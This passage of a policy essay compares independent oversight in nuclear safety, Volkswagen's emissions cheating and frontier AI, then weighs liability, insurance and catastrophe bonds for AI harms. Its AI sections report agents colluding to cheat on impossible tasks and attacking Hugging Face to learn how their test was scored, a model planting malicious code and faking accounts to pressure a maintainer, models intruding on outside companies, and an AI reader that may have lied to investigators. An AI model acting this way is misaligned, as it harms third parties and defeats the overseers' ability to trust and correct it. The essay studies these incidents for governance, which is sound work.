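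The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from the congressional committee that supervised it, according to a history published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the AEC's regulatory work. In June 1971 the AEC issued interim rules for emergency cooling. UCS published its first report on the failed tests a month later, and two national television networks covered it that evening.

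UCS got its data in several ways. Ford collected unclassified reports at AEC headquarters while he was there as a consultant on another subject. Scientists at the AEC's Oak Ridge laboratory shared many of the group's doubts and gave it documents. The AEC released internal memos after the critics' lawyer threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act. Other papers arrived by post in unmarked envelopes.

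The challengers had much less expertise than the AEC. Henry Kendall, the physicist who did most of their technical analysis, later admitted that he had at first been unsure how the two main types of reactor differed. But they only had to find a weak step in the AEC's argument. The interim rules assumed, for example, that fuel rods would keep their shape in an accident, but in tests at Oak Ridge the rods had swollen and burst at temperatures hundreds of degrees below the permitted maximum. The AEC cancelled funding for those tests soon after the results began to appear.

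The forum was a national hearing that began in January 1972. UCS was the technical arm of a coalition of 60 citizens' groups (Ford and Kendall 1974). The coalition's lawyer could cross-examine the AEC's witnesses, which proved very effective. One Oak Ridge scientist read out the names of 28 colleagues who shared his concerns. Milton Shaw, who ran the AEC's reactor development, conceded that his office was censoring the Idaho laboratory's safety reports, though he said it was only keeping them factual. But the hearing board consisted of AEC employees, the critics could not subpoena documents or witnesses, and the AEC's commissioners would make the final decision.

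Insiders had little legal protection. The AEC moved Morris Rosen, who had objected to the interim rules in writing, from branch chief to an advisory role. Curtis Haire, who managed safety research in Idaho, lost that job after testifying about the censorship, though officials denied punishing him. Until 1978, Congress did not specifically protect nuclear workers who reported dangers.

The hearing took 135 days and produced over 22,000 pages of transcript. During the hearing, the AEC told its local boards to ignore the cooling question and carry on licensing 17 new plants. It eventually made changes to the rules that the NRC's historians call small but important and Kendall called largely cosmetic.

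The challengers had more influence on the AEC's structure than on its rules. In 1973 its new chair, Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research on ordinary reactors away from Shaw, who soon resigned. In October 1974 President Gerald Ford signed a law that split the AEC into the NRC and an energy research agency, and both opened in January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025).

UCS was only partly responsible for the division of the AEC. The agency had also lost a court case over environmental reviews and chosen an unsuitable salt mine in Kansas for nuclear waste. After the 1973 oil embargo, President Nixon wanted an agency that could license reactors faster. Splitting the AEC therefore appealed both to people who thought it too lenient and to people who thought it too slow.

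Later events didn't fully support either side. UCS was right that the AEC had too little evidence for its confidence. But larger experiments from 1978 onwards suggested that emergency cooling would work better than the AEC's final rule assumed, and the NRC allowed less pessimistic calculations in 1988. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, coolant escaped through a valve that had stuck open, not through a large broken pipe. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misunderstood what was happening and reduced it to a trickle.

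Complaints of capture continued after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory functions. In *The NRC Puts Safety Second* (The Scientist, 1987), the Union of Concerned Scientists argued that the NRC's first loyalty was still to the industry. The group had a long-standing quarrel with nuclear regulators, so this is not a neutral verdict. But it is plausible, because a change of name and legal duties doesn't immediately change how officials think.

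### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen's critics had an easier task in one respect, because anyone can rent a car. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, paid West Virginia University $70,000 to measure the exhaust of diesel cars on American roads. The ICCT expected cars built for America's strict standards to be clean, and hoped to show European governments that diesels could meet such standards in ordinary driving.

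The team tested two Volkswagens and a BMW by driving them around southern California and up to Seattle. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The BMW met the standard, so the technology itself was not the problem.

Official testing missed Volkswagen's cheating for years. Yacobucci (2015) explains in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* that carmakers selling in the United States had to test their own vehicles after production, and that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) checked only a few dozen vehicles a year in its laboratory. Volkswagen's software recognised the standard test and turned on the full pollution controls only during the test. More tests of the same kind would have failed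 for the same reason, which is called common-cause failure. European governments did more of their own testing before cars went on sale, but they also missed the cheating.

The university already had the right equipment and skills because of an earlier scandal. In the late 1990s American regulators caught makers of truck engines using software that behaved differently in the laboratory and on the road. Part of the resulting $1 billion settlement paid for research into real-world pollution. WVU Magazine's *Double Exposure* (2016) recounts how the university's engineers helped to develop portable measuring equipment. A set cost about $250,000, so a newcomer could not have done the same study for $70,000.

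ICCT was also able to take its results to the EPA and California's air regulator, which had real power because no carmaker can sell a new car in the United States without official certification. The outsiders had shown that Volkswagen's cars were dirty on the road, but it took officials with legal powers to establish why. Volkswagen first blamed a software fault and offered to fix it. The regulators kept testing, and the company admitted the truth after they refused to certify its diesels for 2016. In September 2015 the EPA formally accused Volkswagen of breaking the law.

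Independent analysis was an unreliable safeguard here, because the discovery depended heavily on luck. The engineers had planned to test cars on the East Coast but couldn't find suitable ones, and they tested two Volkswagens because those were available in Los Angeles. By then, cars with the software had been on sale since the 2009 model year.

Regulators in Europe, China, India, South Korea and the United States now routinely measure emissions on the road, according to ICCT. In 2017 ICCT and another foundation set up a permanent programme, the TRUE Initiative, to collect real-world data. The programme cannot withdraw a car's certificate, but regulators no longer have to wait for a chance one-off study.

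### The science court

In the cooling dispute, the AEC appointed the people who heard the evidence against it. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz had already proposed a more neutral way to settle technical disputes in 1967. Journalists later named it the science court, and a presidential task force developed the idea in 1976. A case would go through four steps:

1. Scientists on each side list the factual claims that support their position.
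2. Each side says which of the other's claims it accepts. Those become a list of agreed facts.
3. The two sides question each other's evidence on the remaining claims, in front of judges who are scientists from neighbouring fields.
4. The judges publish what is known and what is not, and elected officials decide what to do about it.

The judges might estimate how many cancers a given amount of radiation would cause, but they would not say how many are acceptable in return for electricity. Their conclusions would stand only until new evidence appeared, according to a summary of *Proposed Science Court*.

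Allan Mazur, a sociologist who served on the task force, described how the plan for a science court gained support and then failed in *The Science Court* (1993). About 250 people attended a conference on the plan in Virginia, and by January 1977 the leaders of the main American scientific societies had endorsed a trial. Then Jimmy Carter replaced Gerald Ford as president, and the new administration had other priorities. The name also hurt the plan, because it suggested an official body that would decide what was true. Other critics doubted that anyone could separate facts from political values.

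Supporters held small trials anyway. Mazur asked two scientists who opposed high-voltage power lines in New York to list their claims about health risks. Their opponents replied that the claims were too vague to test. The two scientists rewrote the list, and their opponents found the new version much better. The two groups had appeared at the same official hearings for three years but had rarely spoken to each other. Kantrowitz organised similar debates at universities on the leaked chemicals at Love Canal and on missile defence.

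Mazur concluded that separating facts from policy was easy in practice, and that the experts disagreed about much less than they had thought. Nobody could settle the remaining disagreements because the data didn't exist. He therefore suggested dropping the judges and keeping a referee to help the two sides write their lists.

This evidence is thin because there were only a few trials, the plan's supporters ran them, and no company stood to lose money. But Mazur's conclusion fits the cooling dispute well. Kendall and several of the AEC's own scientists agreed that nobody could know how the systems would perform without realistic experiments. A panel of neutral judges could have said so sooner, but it could not have supplied the missing data.

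Mazur also found that the side losing the political fight always wanted to take part, while the side that was winning had to be persuaded. An AI developer and an outside evaluator might benefit from listing which facts about a model they agree on and which they dispute. But a developer that can already release the model has little to gain from making such a list, so a law would probably have to require it.

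### Outside analysts of AI

Frontier AI has no equivalent of the AEC, since the companies mostly oversee themselves. Outside analysts therefore often need a company's permission to study it.

METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in is a good example of independent analysis. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through a shared software store. Many had hacking tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they worked together to find ways to cheat. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how their test was scored.

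OpenAI controlled access. It first provided about 285 transcripts of agents' work. When Wijk and colleagues pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice, and they eventually had about 1,300 transcripts. To check whether any were still missing, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the messages. But they could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had shut it down and blocked access to it.

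The two sides also agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and remedies were good enough. The public could therefore learn a great deal from the inquiry about the agents but very little about the company's responsibility. OpenAI published its own findings on the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR had not seen them in advance, and checking them was outside its remit.

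METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to run AI models. The transcripts were far too long for the three researchers to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had lied to them. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that the method used in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* would fail completely if models were conspiring. The objection is serious, but the researchers could not have covered so much material in six days without AI help.

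OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published account. METR said that, apart from the cuts it noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. But Wijk and colleagues also disclosed that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their findings, but analysts who depend on companies for future access face some of the same pressure as auditors who depend on clients for future contracts.

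The British government funds the UK AI Security Institute, so the institute doesn't depend on AI companies for fees or credits. It still depends on them for access to unreleased models, because no British law requires companies to provide it. When the institute publishes its results, readers can compare them with the developer's claims about the same model. This is valuable even when the two agree, since a developer might have reasons to understate its model's dangers.

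In July 2026, during one of the institute's own tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The institute says no harm resulted. In October, the institute and Anthropic each published an analysis of what had gone wrong. Two accounts make it harder for either organisation to put all the blame on the other. But the episode also shows that adding more outside testers carries risk, especially when they test dangerous abilities.

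*California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Union appointed a panel of 60 experts in June 2026. The EU's AI Act requires them to be independent of AI providers. If they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, as EU law defines it, they can formally alert the European Commission. The Commission can then demand information, evaluate the model and fine a company that breaks the rules. This gives the panel a much stronger forum than METR has, but the Commission decides whether to use its powers, and the panel is too new for anyone to know how often the Commission will do so.

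| | UCS, 1971–73 | Volkswagen testers | METR at OpenAI | UK institute | EU panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Public reports, released memos and leaks | Cars from rental firms and a private owner | What OpenAI agreed to share | What developers agree to share | Through the Commission's legal powers |
| Expertise | A few physicists, helped by AEC scientists | Decades of exhaust testing | Three AI researchers and many AI agents | Government technical staff | 60 appointed experts |
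| Money | Little; scientists fitted the work around their jobs | $70,000, plus existing equipment | No fee, but about $400,000 in credits | Government | European Union |
| Forum that must answer | A hearing run by the AEC | Two regulators that could refuse certification | None | None with power over a release | The Commission, which may act |
| Legal protection | A right to take part, but little for AEC staff | Needed no permission | An agreement that let OpenAI redact | No statute of its own | Independence required by law |

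### What outsiders cannot see

Outsiders can test an AI company's public models, but they cannot buy access to its unreleased ones, which may be more capable or have fewer safeguards. Even testing public models can be legally risky, and a company may close the account of someone who tries to make its model misbehave. In 2024, researchers led by Shayne Longpre asked AI companies to promise a "safe harbor" that would protect good-faith testers from both risks.

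Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily allowed METR to test internal models and read their reasoning for its first *Frontier Risk Report* (2026). The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, though they had no editorial control. METR had much better access than UCS did at first. But a company with something to hide could decline to take part, and the public would learn nothing about its models.

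Incidents are even harder to see. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. A contractor had accidentally connected a test to the internet, and nobody had noticed the intrusions at the time. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knows about these cases only because the companies chose to reveal them. They propose licensed verifiers, and both have an interest in that proposal because Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, the organisation behind California's SB 813, and Gillian Hadfield helped invent regulatory markets.

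The suggestion that no independent body would have discovered any of this is slightly overstated. Hugging Face's security team noticed suspicious activity, so a victim can sometimes raise the alarm. But a victim sees only the break-in and would need the developer's records to learn which model was responsible and why it acted that way.

A duty to report incidents would not have revealed the Anthropic cases any sooner, because Anthropic didn't know about them. Somebody has to find such incidents in the records before a company can report them. METR wants companies to log them systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Ideally, independent researchers would carry out those investigations or at least review them. They could then look for patterns the company had missed,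 instead of seeing only the incidents it chose to show them.

### Outsiders who are wrong, partisan or paid

Outsiders make mistakes too. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, two scientists at a laboratory funded by the AEC, calculated that nuclear power could cause 17,000 extra cancers a year in the United States, a figure they later raised to 32,000. They assumed that everyone in the country would receive the maximum dose allowed at the boundary of a nuclear plant. The AEC pointed out that this was impossible, and according to the NRC's historians, most radiation experts thought the real risk was far smaller. The AEC nevertheless proposed making the limits about 100 times stricter in 1971, partly to reassure the public.

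The exaggeration may have led to a better rule, or it may have made electricity more expensive for little benefit. Wrong warnings can also lead to deaths. If fear of reactors makes a country burn more coal, for example, more people will die from air pollution. People should therefore listen to independent analysts without automatically believing them.

Companies can also pay for outside research to create doubt. In January 1954 American cigarette makers announced a new research committee in hundreds of newspaper advertisements and promised to support independent work on smoking and health. The committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, funded respectable scientists. Much of their research was sound but concerned other possible causes of disease, which helped the companies claim that the case against cigarettes was still open. In 1969 an executive at one of the companies wrote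 in a memo, "Doubt is our product." The council closed under a legal settlement in 1998.

That year Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero published a study of 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. Of the 31 articles by authors with links to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful. Only 10 of the other 75 did. The figures don't prove that money changed anyone's mind, because the industry might have sought out scientists who already agreed with it, but the articles are just as misleading to readers either way.

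A sponsor can mislead people without asking anyone to lie. Suppose an AI company pays for 20 honest studies of whether its model can help someone build a weapon. The model can, but each study has a 30% chance of missing the danger, so on average six will find nothing. If the company publishes only those six, the public sees six competent teams agreeing that the model is safe. The company could also mislead the public by choosing research questions that are unlikely to produce bad news.

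Disclosing who paid is therefore not enough. Analysts should also say who chose the questions, who could stop publication and what they were not allowed to examine, as METR did. Registering every study before it begins would prevent a company from hiding the 14 that found a danger. It would also help if contracts guaranteed the right to publish everything except details that would be dangerous to reveal.

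The most useful safeguard is to let other people repeat the work. California and the EPA didn't have to trust ICCT's motives, because they could test Volkswagens themselves. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat METR's analysis, because the full transcripts are confidential. OpenAI could give the same transcripts to a second team, chosen and paid by someone else, and ask it to check a sample. If that team used a different company's AI model to read them, it would be less likely to repeat GPT-5.6 Sol's mistakes.

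Accepting evidence only from qualified experts could exclude people who ask useful questions. At the AEC's hearing, industry lawyers objected that Daniel Ford lacked expert qualifications, and Ford admitted that he had never studied physics at college. The board provisionally let him question witnesses, and he asked Shaw what experimental evidence supported his written testimony. Shaw, who had spent more than 20 years in the business, could not name any document he had consulted.

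## Spillovers, liability and insurance

The exhaust from Volkswagen's diesels mostly harmed people other than the drivers, so the drivers had little reason to complain about it. Competition between carmakers doesn't prevent this kind of spillover, because it rewards a company for pleasing its customers.

Suppose two companies sell the same AI service for $100 a month. A safeguard would cost $5 per customer and prevent $20 of expected harm to outsiders. A company that adds the safeguard has to raise its price to $105 or earn less. Its customers gain nothing from the extra $5, so some leave. Over time the company without the safeguard gains market share, even if the people running both companies would prefer to be careful.

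Competition works better when customers are the people at risk. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) distinguishes accidents that hurt a product's buyers from accidents that hurt third parties. Buyers tend to avoid a product with a bad safety record, which leaves the courts less to do, but third parties can't respond this way because they aren't the ones buying it. Cristian Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, though the company did not fund the research.

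### Bargaining with the victims

In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that the people involved can sometimes solve the problem themselves. Suppose smoke from a factory costs the laundry next door $500 a day, and a filter would cost the factory $300 a day. If the laundry has a legal right to clean air, the factory will buy the filter because that is cheaper than paying for the damage. If the factory has a legal right to pollute, the laundry can offer it $400 a day to use a filter, which leaves each of them $100 a day better off. The factory installs the filter in both cases, and the legal right determines who pays for it.

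Coase knew that private bargaining works only when it is cheap. Suppose an AI model exposes 100 million people to an expected harm of $20 each, or $2 billion, and a safeguard costing $500 million, or $5 per person, would remove the danger. Somebody would have to find all these people, convince them that the danger is real and collect the money, which could easily cost more than $20 per person. Each person would also do best by letting the others pay. Giving everyone a legal right to be safe wouldn't solve the problem, because the developer would then need the consent of all 100 million people, and any of them could hold out for more money.

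Bargaining is easier between companies and their customers. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on California's AI policy, supports letting developers, users and intermediaries divide liability by contract, but not liability for harm to third parties, who have no contract. Contracts can also push risk onto whoever has the least bargaining power. OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability to a business customer at the previous twelve months' fees, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

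Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. It later asked OpenAI for a full log of the agents' actions and $100 million of computing power for community defences. OpenAI had not agreed to either request when CSIS published its report. Bargaining over an AI accident is unlikely to get much easier than this, since it involved one well-informed victim and one known company.

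### Four remedies that leave competition in place

Governments can make a careless company pay for the harm it causes, or require every company to take the same care. With either remedy, the careful company in the first example stops losing customers for being careful. The two differ in when the company pays and in what someone must know for them to work.

| Remedy | When the company pays | What somebody needs to know |
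|---|---|---|
| Liability | After the harm | A court: who caused the harm and how large it was |
| Tax on harm | As it creates the risk | The government: the expected harm from each unit of the activity |
| Compulsory insurance | Every year, in premiums | The insurer: how risky each company is |
| Common minimum standard | When it buys the safeguard | The government: which safeguards work and who has skipped them |

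Since 1992 Sweden has charged operators of large boilers for every kilogram of nitrogen oxides they emit, then shared the money among them according to the energy they produce. Plants that are cleaner than average get back more than they pay, so each gains by being cleaner than its competitors. The scheme relies on instruments that measure emissions, and no instrument exists for measuring the chance that an AI model will help someone start a pandemic.

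A minimum standard is the simplest way to prevent the loss of customers, since both companies would have to charge about $105. It works badly if the required safeguard suits only one company, and it gives neither a reason to exceed the standard.

Liability requires the least knowledge in advance. As LawAI points out, the damages a company can expect to pay grow with the risk it creates, and the company can choose the cheapest way to reduce that risk. How well this works depends on what a victim has to prove. The usual rule is negligence, under which the victim must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, which American courts apply to blasting with dynamite and keeping tigers, the company pays even if it was careful.

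The law professor Gabriel Weil wants strict liability for frontier AI. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he argues that courts in negligence cases ask narrow questions, such as whether a driver was speeding, and rarely whether the trip was worth the danger. A developer that ran all the usual tests would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew the tests were inadequate. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) takes a more positive view of negligence, noting that American courts look for reasonable practice and not merely common practice, so a voluntary standard can carry legal weight. A published standard would make it easier to sue a developer that failed to meet it, but would do little about a danger that even the best available methods can't yet control.

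Strict liability can also discourage useful products, because benefits spill over to strangers just as harms do. When Astra found flaws in Chrome's code, people who had never paid OpenAI stood to gain. A developer that has to pay for all the harm it does to strangers, but can't charge them for the benefits, may hold back a product that would have helped more people than it hurt. Weil replies that developers and their customers should be willing to pay if the benefits exceed the risks, but that is true only of benefits that reach the customers.

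### When the damage is larger than the company

A company is judgment-proof if it can't afford to pay for the harm it causes. A firm worth $10 billion might have a 1% chance of causing $200 billion of damage. The expected harm is $2 billion, but the firm can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected liability is only $0.1 billion. A precaution that removed the risk for $0.5 billion would be worthwhile for society, but the firm's owners would lose money by buying it. Stricter liability would not help, because the firm would still have only $10 billion to lose.

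Now suppose the law makes the firm carry $100 billion of insurance. A fair premium, equal to the insurer's expected loss, is $1 billion. If the firm takes the precaution, the risk and the premium both fall to zero.

| | Expected cost to the firm without the precaution | Expected cost with the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $0.1 billion | $0.5 billion |
| $100 billion of cover, and the insurer can see the precaution | $1.1 billion | $0.5 billion |
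| $100 billion of cover, and the insurer can't see the precaution | $1.1 billion | $1.5 billion |

The insurance changes the firm's decision only if the insurer can tell whether the firm has taken the precaution. Otherwise the firm pays the $1 billion premium either way, and again has no good financial reason to spend another $0.5 billion on the precaution.

At a fair price, the firm needs more than $40 billion of cover before the precaution pays for itself. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion from commercial insurers. With that much cover, at a fair price of $0.2 billion, the firm would still be better off skipping the precaution.

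A richer firm, worth $100 billion, would have an expected liability of $1 billion and would buy the precaution even without insurance. Trout judged in 2025 that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each absorb a $20 billion claim, but that most AI start-ups could not. A start-up that is running out of cash has even less reason to be careful than its size suggests, because it may fail before anyone sues it.

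There is evidence that insurance can reduce this kind of harm. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White found that leaks from underground fuel tanks in Michigan became more than 20% less frequent after the state stopped using a public fund to clean them up and left tank owners to buy private insurance. Leaks fell because insurers charged more for leak-prone tanks, and owners closed or replaced them. Judson Boomhower found that requiring oil and gas producers in Texas to insure against environmental damage drove out some small firms with poor records. Insurers can learn the risks of fuel tanks and wells fairly quickly because there are many of them and they leak often.

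### Insurers with their own money at stake

An insurer that must pay for a company's accidents has a reason to prevent them. It can inspect the company, require safeguards, or charge more if the company is careless. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout 2026) describes how fire insurers encouraged brick buildings in eighteenth-century Philadelphia, and how American car insurers later paid for crash ratings and lobbied for airbags.

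AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance in place of licensed verifiers (IVOs) that developers choose and pay. If developers chose their insurers, they could still look for a lenient one. Like a lenient verifier, that insurer would risk its licence and future fees, but it would also have to pay for the accidents it failed to prevent.

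Insurance can make a company less careful because the insurer will pay for its accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers therefore reduce harm only if their inspections and prices prevent more of it than the cover causes, and several things can stop that from happening.

One problem is competition for premiums. Suppose a developer needs $2 billion of cover and has a 1% chance each year of a disaster that would use all of it. A careful insurer charges $20 million, the expected annual loss, plus the cost of its inspections. A careless rival charges $10 million and inspects nothing. There is a 90% chance that ten years will pass without a disaster, during which the careless insurer collects $100 million and looks like the better business. If it has only $500 million to pay claims, it is as judgment-proof as its clients. Governments can limit this risk by accepting only insurers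 with plenty of capital, but those insurers can still compete by inspecting less.

Insurers can also reduce what they owe without reducing harm. After some cyberattacks, insurers have provided lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the victim company, because the findings could become evidence of negligence. This may have saved money in court, but it kept the company from learning how to prevent the next attack. Trout suggests disclosure rules, which would limit what lawyers can withhold, and strict liability, which would give them less reason to withhold findings because negligence would not have to be proved.

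According to CSIS, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff concluded that cyber insurers largely failed as overseers because they competed on price and breadth of cover instead of insisting on good security. Trout replies that many insurers now scan their clients' systems continuously and require basic protections such as a second step at login. Cyber insurance has mostly been profitable, which suggests that insurers price the total risk well enough, but not that they can tell careful clients from careless ones. If premiums depend only on how widely a developer sells its model, they give the developer a reason to sell less but not to make the model safer.

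### Poor data and correlated losses

Insurers can sometimes estimate the risk of a new technology before it has a long record of accidents. According to Trout, a 1981 study inferred from nuclear insurers' premiums that they expected a serious accident about once in 400 years of a reactor's operation, whereas a government study had estimated once in 20,000. Later experience was closer to the insurers' figure. Their estimate may have been less accurate than this suggests, because insurers charge extra for uncertainty and profit, which makes the risk inferred from their premiums higher than the risk they actually expect.

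Insurers do much worse with dangers they haven't thought of. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well, while many business interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. Before September 11, 2001, American insurers commonly covered terrorism at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and many then stopped offering this coverage or raised its price sharply.

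Correlated losses are a problem even when an insurer knows the average risk exactly. Suppose it covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $10 million. If their losses are independent, about ten will claim in a typical year and almost never more than 20, so the insurer needs about $200 million in reserve. But if all 1,000 rely on the same AI model and fail together, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $10 billion and otherwise pays nothing. The average loss is the same, but the insurer needs 50 times as much in reserve.

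### Insurers withdraw from AI

More than 60 American insurers have responded to these problems by applying to exclude some AI-related losses from business policies, and state regulators have approved over 80% of the requests, according to CSIS. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose cover for an accident that somebody wrongly blamed on AI.

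OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of insurance cover for AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a single copyright case. Specialist insurers sell AI cover to other businesses, but the largest policies pay out no more than $25 million to $50 million.

CSIS calls insurance the most important regulator of AI use in the United States in practice, since many businesses won't do what they can't insure. That may be too strong, because insurers with permission to exclude AI may not do so. AIG, for example, got permission but said it had no current plans to use it. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect a market for AI cover to develop as the cyber market did. Fathom, which promotes IVOs, sponsored the CSIS research, which has licensing IVOs as one of its main recommendations.

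The withdrawal is also a crude form of oversight. An insurer that excludes all AI treats a hospital with careful controls the same as one with none, so neither can lower its premium by being safer. The withdrawal hardly affects the danger from models that developers keep for internal use, since developers can operate without insurance unless the law requires it.

### A compulsory policy for frontier developers

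Trout compares two ways to make insurance compulsory. One is a broad scheme that would make many AI companies carry perhaps $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm. Insurers would compete to sell it, but they would exclude catastrophes if they could, and would mostly wait to learn the risks from claims. The largest companies would insure themselves through captives, insurers that they own. A captive is hardly an independent check on its parent, because it spends the parent's money.

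Trout's preferred scheme would apply only to the few developers at the frontier and to certain catastrophes. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover from a financially strong insurer, and captive insurers would not count. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6% to 10% of the amount covered for a policy of a few hundred million dollars. Probably nobody would sell a policy above $500 million.

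The government would therefore have to help create an insurer. Developers could form a mutual, a non-profit insurer that its customers own. If they refused, the government could push insurance companies into a joint pool. An insurer that served only a few developers, and could lose billions on any of them, would have good reason to hire experts and study the dangers before an accident.

Even so, $2 billion is small compared with the worst damage. For the $10 billion firm in the earlier example, a $2 billion policy would have a fair price of $20 million. At 10% of the amount covered, it would cost $200 million, still too little to make the $500 million precaution worth buying. To get the firm to take the precaution, the insurer would have to make it a condition of cover.

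If a developer can't operate without cover and only one insurer sells it, that insurer has close to a veto over the industry. Trout sees advantages in a single insurer, since it would not lose business to a cheaper rival and would gain more from its own safety research. But under negligence law, it might prefer to keep the industry's usual standard of care low, so that courts expected less of its clients. If the insurer were a mutual, the companies it oversaw would also own it. They would have a financial reason to stop one another from being reckless, though they might also agree on standards that suited them all.

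### Catastrophe bonds

Investors could supply some of the money that insurers won't. Insurers already use catastrophe bonds to share the cost of hurricanes and earthquakes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes a version for AI developers, which would work in four steps:

1. Investors put money into a separate fund, which holds it in safe assets.
2. The developer pays the investors each year for taking the risk.
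3. If no catastrophe happens before the bond ends, the investors get their money back.
4. If a catastrophe meets the bond's conditions, the fund pays out and the investors lose some or all of their money.

The money is already in the fund, so the investors can't go bankrupt when a claim is due. The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and adds four to six times that amount to attract investors, so developers would pay 10% to 14% of the cover each year. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, they could buy $350 million to $500 million of cover. That would pay for at most 0.25% of the damage in the $200 billion disaster.

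Insurance that pays only after a court awards damages is accurate but slow. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI system seizing more than a set amount of computing power, is quicker, but the payment might not match the harm. Insurance could also pay when losses across the industry pass a set level, but careful developers would then share the cost of a careless developer's mistakes.

Bond investors also can't inspect developers as an insurer would. The proposal relies instead on an independent index of each developer's safety, which would set part of that developer's yearly payment. The index would work much like a credit rating, so it would matter a great deal who chose and paid the people who compiled it. Investors may also be put off because an AI catastrophe would probably push down technology shares just as the bond lost them money. AI Frontiers argues that if the bonds failed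 to sell at plausible prices, the danger would seem to be greater than developers or regulators assumed. It could also mean that investors didn't trust the index or the payout conditions.

### The nuclear precedent

The US Congress faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when utilities would not build reactors without affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited their liability and set up a system that now has two layers. Each plant carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all large reactors share the rest, up to about $158 million per reactor, according to the Congressional Research Service. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the total for the two layers at over $16 billion.

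The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that any compensation above that amount needs a decision by Congress, and that the Act doesn't specify where the money would come from. Owners would also pay no more than $24.7 million per reactor a year, so paying a full share would take more than six years.

The system has had one large test, at Three Mile Island in 1979. Insurers immediately gave evacuated families money for living expenses, according to ProgramBusiness' *III Insurance for Nuclear Accidents*. The private insurance covered all claims and legal costs, which came to about $71 million. The system therefore worked well for a moderate accident, but nobody has had to use the shared layer.

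A large accident could overwhelm both layers. In 2016 Japan's government estimated that the Fukushima disaster would cost 21.5 trillion yen (roughly $190 billion), of which about 8 trillion yen was for dismantling the plant. Japanese law had made the operator liable without limit, but this did not solve the judgment-proof problem. The operator couldn't pay, and the government took control of it.

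Critics of Price-Anderson call its liability cap a subsidy and object that it protects even negligent operators, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. Weil argues that a cap makes sense only if liability is mainly meant to compensate victims. If it is meant to prevent disasters, the cap is a mistake, because a company has no financial reason to prevent damage beyond it.

It is harder to tell how much the system has improved safety. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells the private cover, inspects plants and charges higher premiums for the less safe ones. Trout partly credits insurers for a more than tenfold fall in critical incidents at American reactors. But after Three Mile Island, the NRC also tightened its rules and the industry set up an institute to inspect its own plants.

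The shared layer probably gives owners little financial incentive to improve safety. A well-run reactor owes the same share as a badly run one. If there were a 1% chance each year of an accident large enough to use the whole layer, each reactor's expected cost would be only about $1.6 million a year. Owners had much more to fear from a public backlash that closed every plant.

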